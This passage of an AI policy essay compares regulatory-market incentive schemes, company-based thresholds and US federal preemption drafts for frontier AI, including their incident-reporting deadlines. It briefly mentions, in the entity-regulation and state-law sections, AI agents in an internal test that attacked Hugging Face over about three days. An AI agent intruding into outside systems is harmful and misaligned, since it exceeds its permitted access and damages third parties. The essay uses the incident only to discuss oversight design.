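*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government should pay private regulators. It extends the racing model of Han and colleagues, in which a careless team moves faster but risks a disaster. A regulator first decides whether to spend 1 unit on detection methods that give it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. Without them it catches nobody. Companies see this choice before they decide how careful to be, and one that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a careful company. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever of their peers earn the most.

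The government can offer a bounty, which it pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. Or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator earns on average:

| How companies behave | Bounty, good methods | Bounty, poor methods | Vigilant, good methods | Vigilant, poor methods |
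|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only if the regulator has good methods | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because companies that can see how good their regulator is will adapt to it. Under a bounty, a regulator that invests in good methods deters its companies from being careless, so it catches nobody and loses the cost of its investment. It earns more by not investing, and the companies then go back to being careless. A larger bounty doesn't help. A bounty of 2 would make good methods profitable against companies that were always careless (−1 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.2), but once the companies adapted, the regulator would lose 1 again.

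A vigilant payment rewards the regulator for a year in which nothing went wrong. It only has to exceed the extra cost of good methods, at least if poor methods catch nobody. In the simulations, many regulators invest in good methods and many companies become careful, but not all. When companies are careful whatever happens, as in the first row, a regulator earns 1.2 with poor methods and only 0.2 with good ones. Regulators therefore grow complacent, and some companies become careless again.

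Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a single government regulator that has the same 60% detection rate. The government regulator does better when the risk is high enough for carelessness to hurt the companies as a group, because every company becomes careful. But it also slows companies down when the risk is low. Private regulators mostly stop investing in those cases, because careless companies are hard to deter and the regulators keep losing their payments. Averaged over many levels of risk, the market does better.

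That result depends heavily on whose losses the model counts. In the main version, a disaster ruins only the careless company. Bova and colleagues give the example of language models with an average disaster risk of 50%, where skipping precautions makes a company four times as fast. A careless company then expects 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the winnings of a careful one, so regulation counts as a mistake in the model despite an even chance of disaster. They also try a version in which disasters hurt the public, with harm equal to 20% of the benefits of having AI sooner. Regulation then does much more good, and the market's main advantage over a government regulator, that it avoids slowing companies down too much, matters little.

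A vigilant payment also works only if the government eventually learns what a regulator missed. The model assumes that it always does. If it learns of only a share m of the missed cases, a regulator with poor methods keeps a payment of g with probability 1 − m. Good methods then pay better only when

g − 1 > g × (1 − m), or g > 1/m

If the government discovers a quarter of the missed cases, the payment has to be more than four times the extra cost of good methods. A government therefore needs capable investigators of its own, so Bova and colleagues regard regulatory markets as a complement to government monitoring. The simulations have 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than frontier AI has, and leave out collusion between them.

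The warning about bounties probably applies more widely than the exact numbers do. Bova and colleagues point out that reputation can act as a bounty if the regulators that expose the most wrongdoing get the most work. Regulators might then exaggerate what they find. Anthropic's idea of rating evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning avoids this, because a careful report that found nothing wrong could still earn a high rating.

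### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, who proposed legal immunity for certified developers, has also suggested changing whom the rules cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that duties should depend on the company rather than on the computing power used to train a particular model. One threshold they suggest is annual spending of $1 billion on AI research and development.

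They argue, in part, that training is becoming a poor guide to a model's abilities, because developers can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Many dangers also come from how a company works, including how it protects its models from theft and what it does with models it hasn't released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered them.

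A company could escape such a rule by finding a cheaper way to build a dangerous model. If it spent $300 million a year, it would be below the threshold whatever its model could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose company-based rules as the only kind, so a legislature could keep other rules for such cases. Anthropic's framework would also miss a small company, because it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

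American law has already moved partly this way. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the federal FRONTIER Act would also vary its duties with a developer's size. A company-based rule can require anything from a yearly report to a licence, so changing the threshold doesn't determine whether anyone could stop a release.

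### One federal law in place of the state laws

OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism". States would first develop common rules, and Congress would then adopt them nationwide and override state laws on the same risks. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that California, New York and Illinois were already moving towards a common baseline. The federal law would keep the main duties in those states' laws and add CAISI's evaluations. States could still legislate on other subjects, such as protecting young people, and developers would have no blanket protection from liability.

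Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a similar plan in the same week of June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have needed an independent audit every six months and faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft was stricter than state laws in some important ways. Its audits would have been twice as frequent as Illinois's, and a 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law.

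Unions and safety groups still objected. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state legislators had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who supports the draft, argued when it came out that fifty different state laws could make America fall behind China. Supporters could also say that the draft left states in charge of how people use AI. That won't satisfy critics who think the most important safety decisions come earlier, when a company builds the model.

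State frontier laws don't let the government block a release, and neither plan would have changed that. A national law of this kind could therefore replace them all without adding that power.

### Which proposals would replace anything?

| Proposal | What would disappear | New power | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility regulation | Developers' freedom to set prices and choose customers | A commission sets prices and terms | Only with a separate certificate |
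| A government AI laboratory | Nothing | The government builds its own models | Only its own |
| Government takeover | Private control, and perhaps the laws written for private developers | The government decides what to build | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework | Nothing, unless Congress overrides matching state rules | An agency or court acts on violations | Yes, under the stronger options |
| OpenAI's plan | State frontier safety laws | Compulsory federal evaluation | No |
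| Regulatory markets | Safety frameworks that developers write for themselves | Licensed private regulators | If their licences allow it |
| Company-based rules | Thresholds based on one model | Oversight of the whole company | Depends on the duties |

A government takeover would be the most complete replacement, and OpenAI's plan would replace state regulation. Regulatory markets could replace existing laws or add to them, because a legislature might make developers obey a private regulator as well as those laws. Anthropic's framework is mainly an addition, even though it includes the strongest power over private developers, the power to stop a release. A legislature could therefore pass a law to create that power and leave developers' other duties in force.

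### Years without settled rules

Congress could override the state laws in a day, but the federal rules would take years to work. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan depends on tests for loss of control that nobody has agreed on and on qualified auditors, of whom there are very few. Even agreeing on definitions can take a long time. In 2022, Congress passed a law that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident they must report. "Critical safety incident" could be just as hard to define for AI.

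This gap could have been especially harmful under the June draft, because its audit rules and its limits on the states both expired after three years. If CAISI had needed two years to license enough auditors, there would have been only one year of proper audits, or two audits per developer at the six-monthly rate. Congress would then have had very little evidence of how the system worked when deciding whether to renew it.

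Congress could avoid most of the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty was operating. For example, Illinois's audits could continue until CAISI had licensed enough auditors to carry out the federal ones. Anthropic would have Congress override state law only after enacting a regime at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. But a rigorous law may have no staff, tests or auditors on the day it passes, so the condition should also require the regime to be operating.

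Some parts would take less time. Khan thinks Congress could set up public reporting quickly because California's law and the EU's code of practice already provide templates, and that it could copy whistleblower protections from existing statutes. She adds that government staff might start evaluating frontier developers sooner than a new industry of private auditors could, because there are only about five of these developers.

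### What states could lose

The wording of a pre-emption clause decides which protections survive. New York's deadline of 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident is a useful test. The June draft would have allowed 15 days, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Anthropic's framework also allows 15 days. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a narrower clause in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which would override a state law only where the two conflict. Under each approach, the likely result for New York would be:

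| Proposal | State laws it would override | New York's 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| June House draft | Laws on how companies develop models | Probably replaced by 15 days in most cases |
| OpenAI's plan | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Replaced by whatever deadline Congress chose |
| Anthropic's framework | Only the functions that a strong federal law expressly takes over | Replaced if Congress took over incident reporting |
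| Blackburn's draft | Only laws that conflict with it | Survives unless it conflicts |
| Trahan's November outline | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Survives |

A longer reporting deadline could leave a regulator unable to act in time. The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a regulator that heard about it after 15 days could not have stopped it, and even one that heard within 72 hours might have been too late.

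States could also lose protections that have little to do with catastrophes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office named two California laws that the June draft would reach. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of the other requires watermarks on AI content. OpenAI's phrase "the same frontier safety risks" seems narrower, but Khan expects years of lawsuits over what it covers unless Congress defines it precisely. A state unsure which of its laws survived might stop enforcing some that are still valid.

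### If Congress does not act

The Senate voted 99–1 against broad pre-emption in 2025, and an attempt to attach it to the defence bill for 2026 also failed. The June draft was later split into 11 bills to get it through the committees faster. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought Congress could recombine the bills for a vote in December, but he called the process "frustratingly slow".

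The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues also cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, on a version of the bill that also expands incident reporting and adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats would then need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who prefers voluntary safeguards, could veto the bill.

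Delay could make a federal law harder or easier to pass. *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology law think tank, told a panel that pre-emption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the state laws differ. Lehane's argument implies that waiting could make it easier, because Congress can copy state laws more easily if they agree. For frontier safety, the evidence so far fits Lehane's argument better, because New York and Illinois followed California closely. But Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and those states may want stricter rules than California's.

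If Congress does nothing, developers will keep their duties under the state laws unless the Justice Department successfully challenges those laws in court, but no state could use its frontier AI law to stop a dangerous release.
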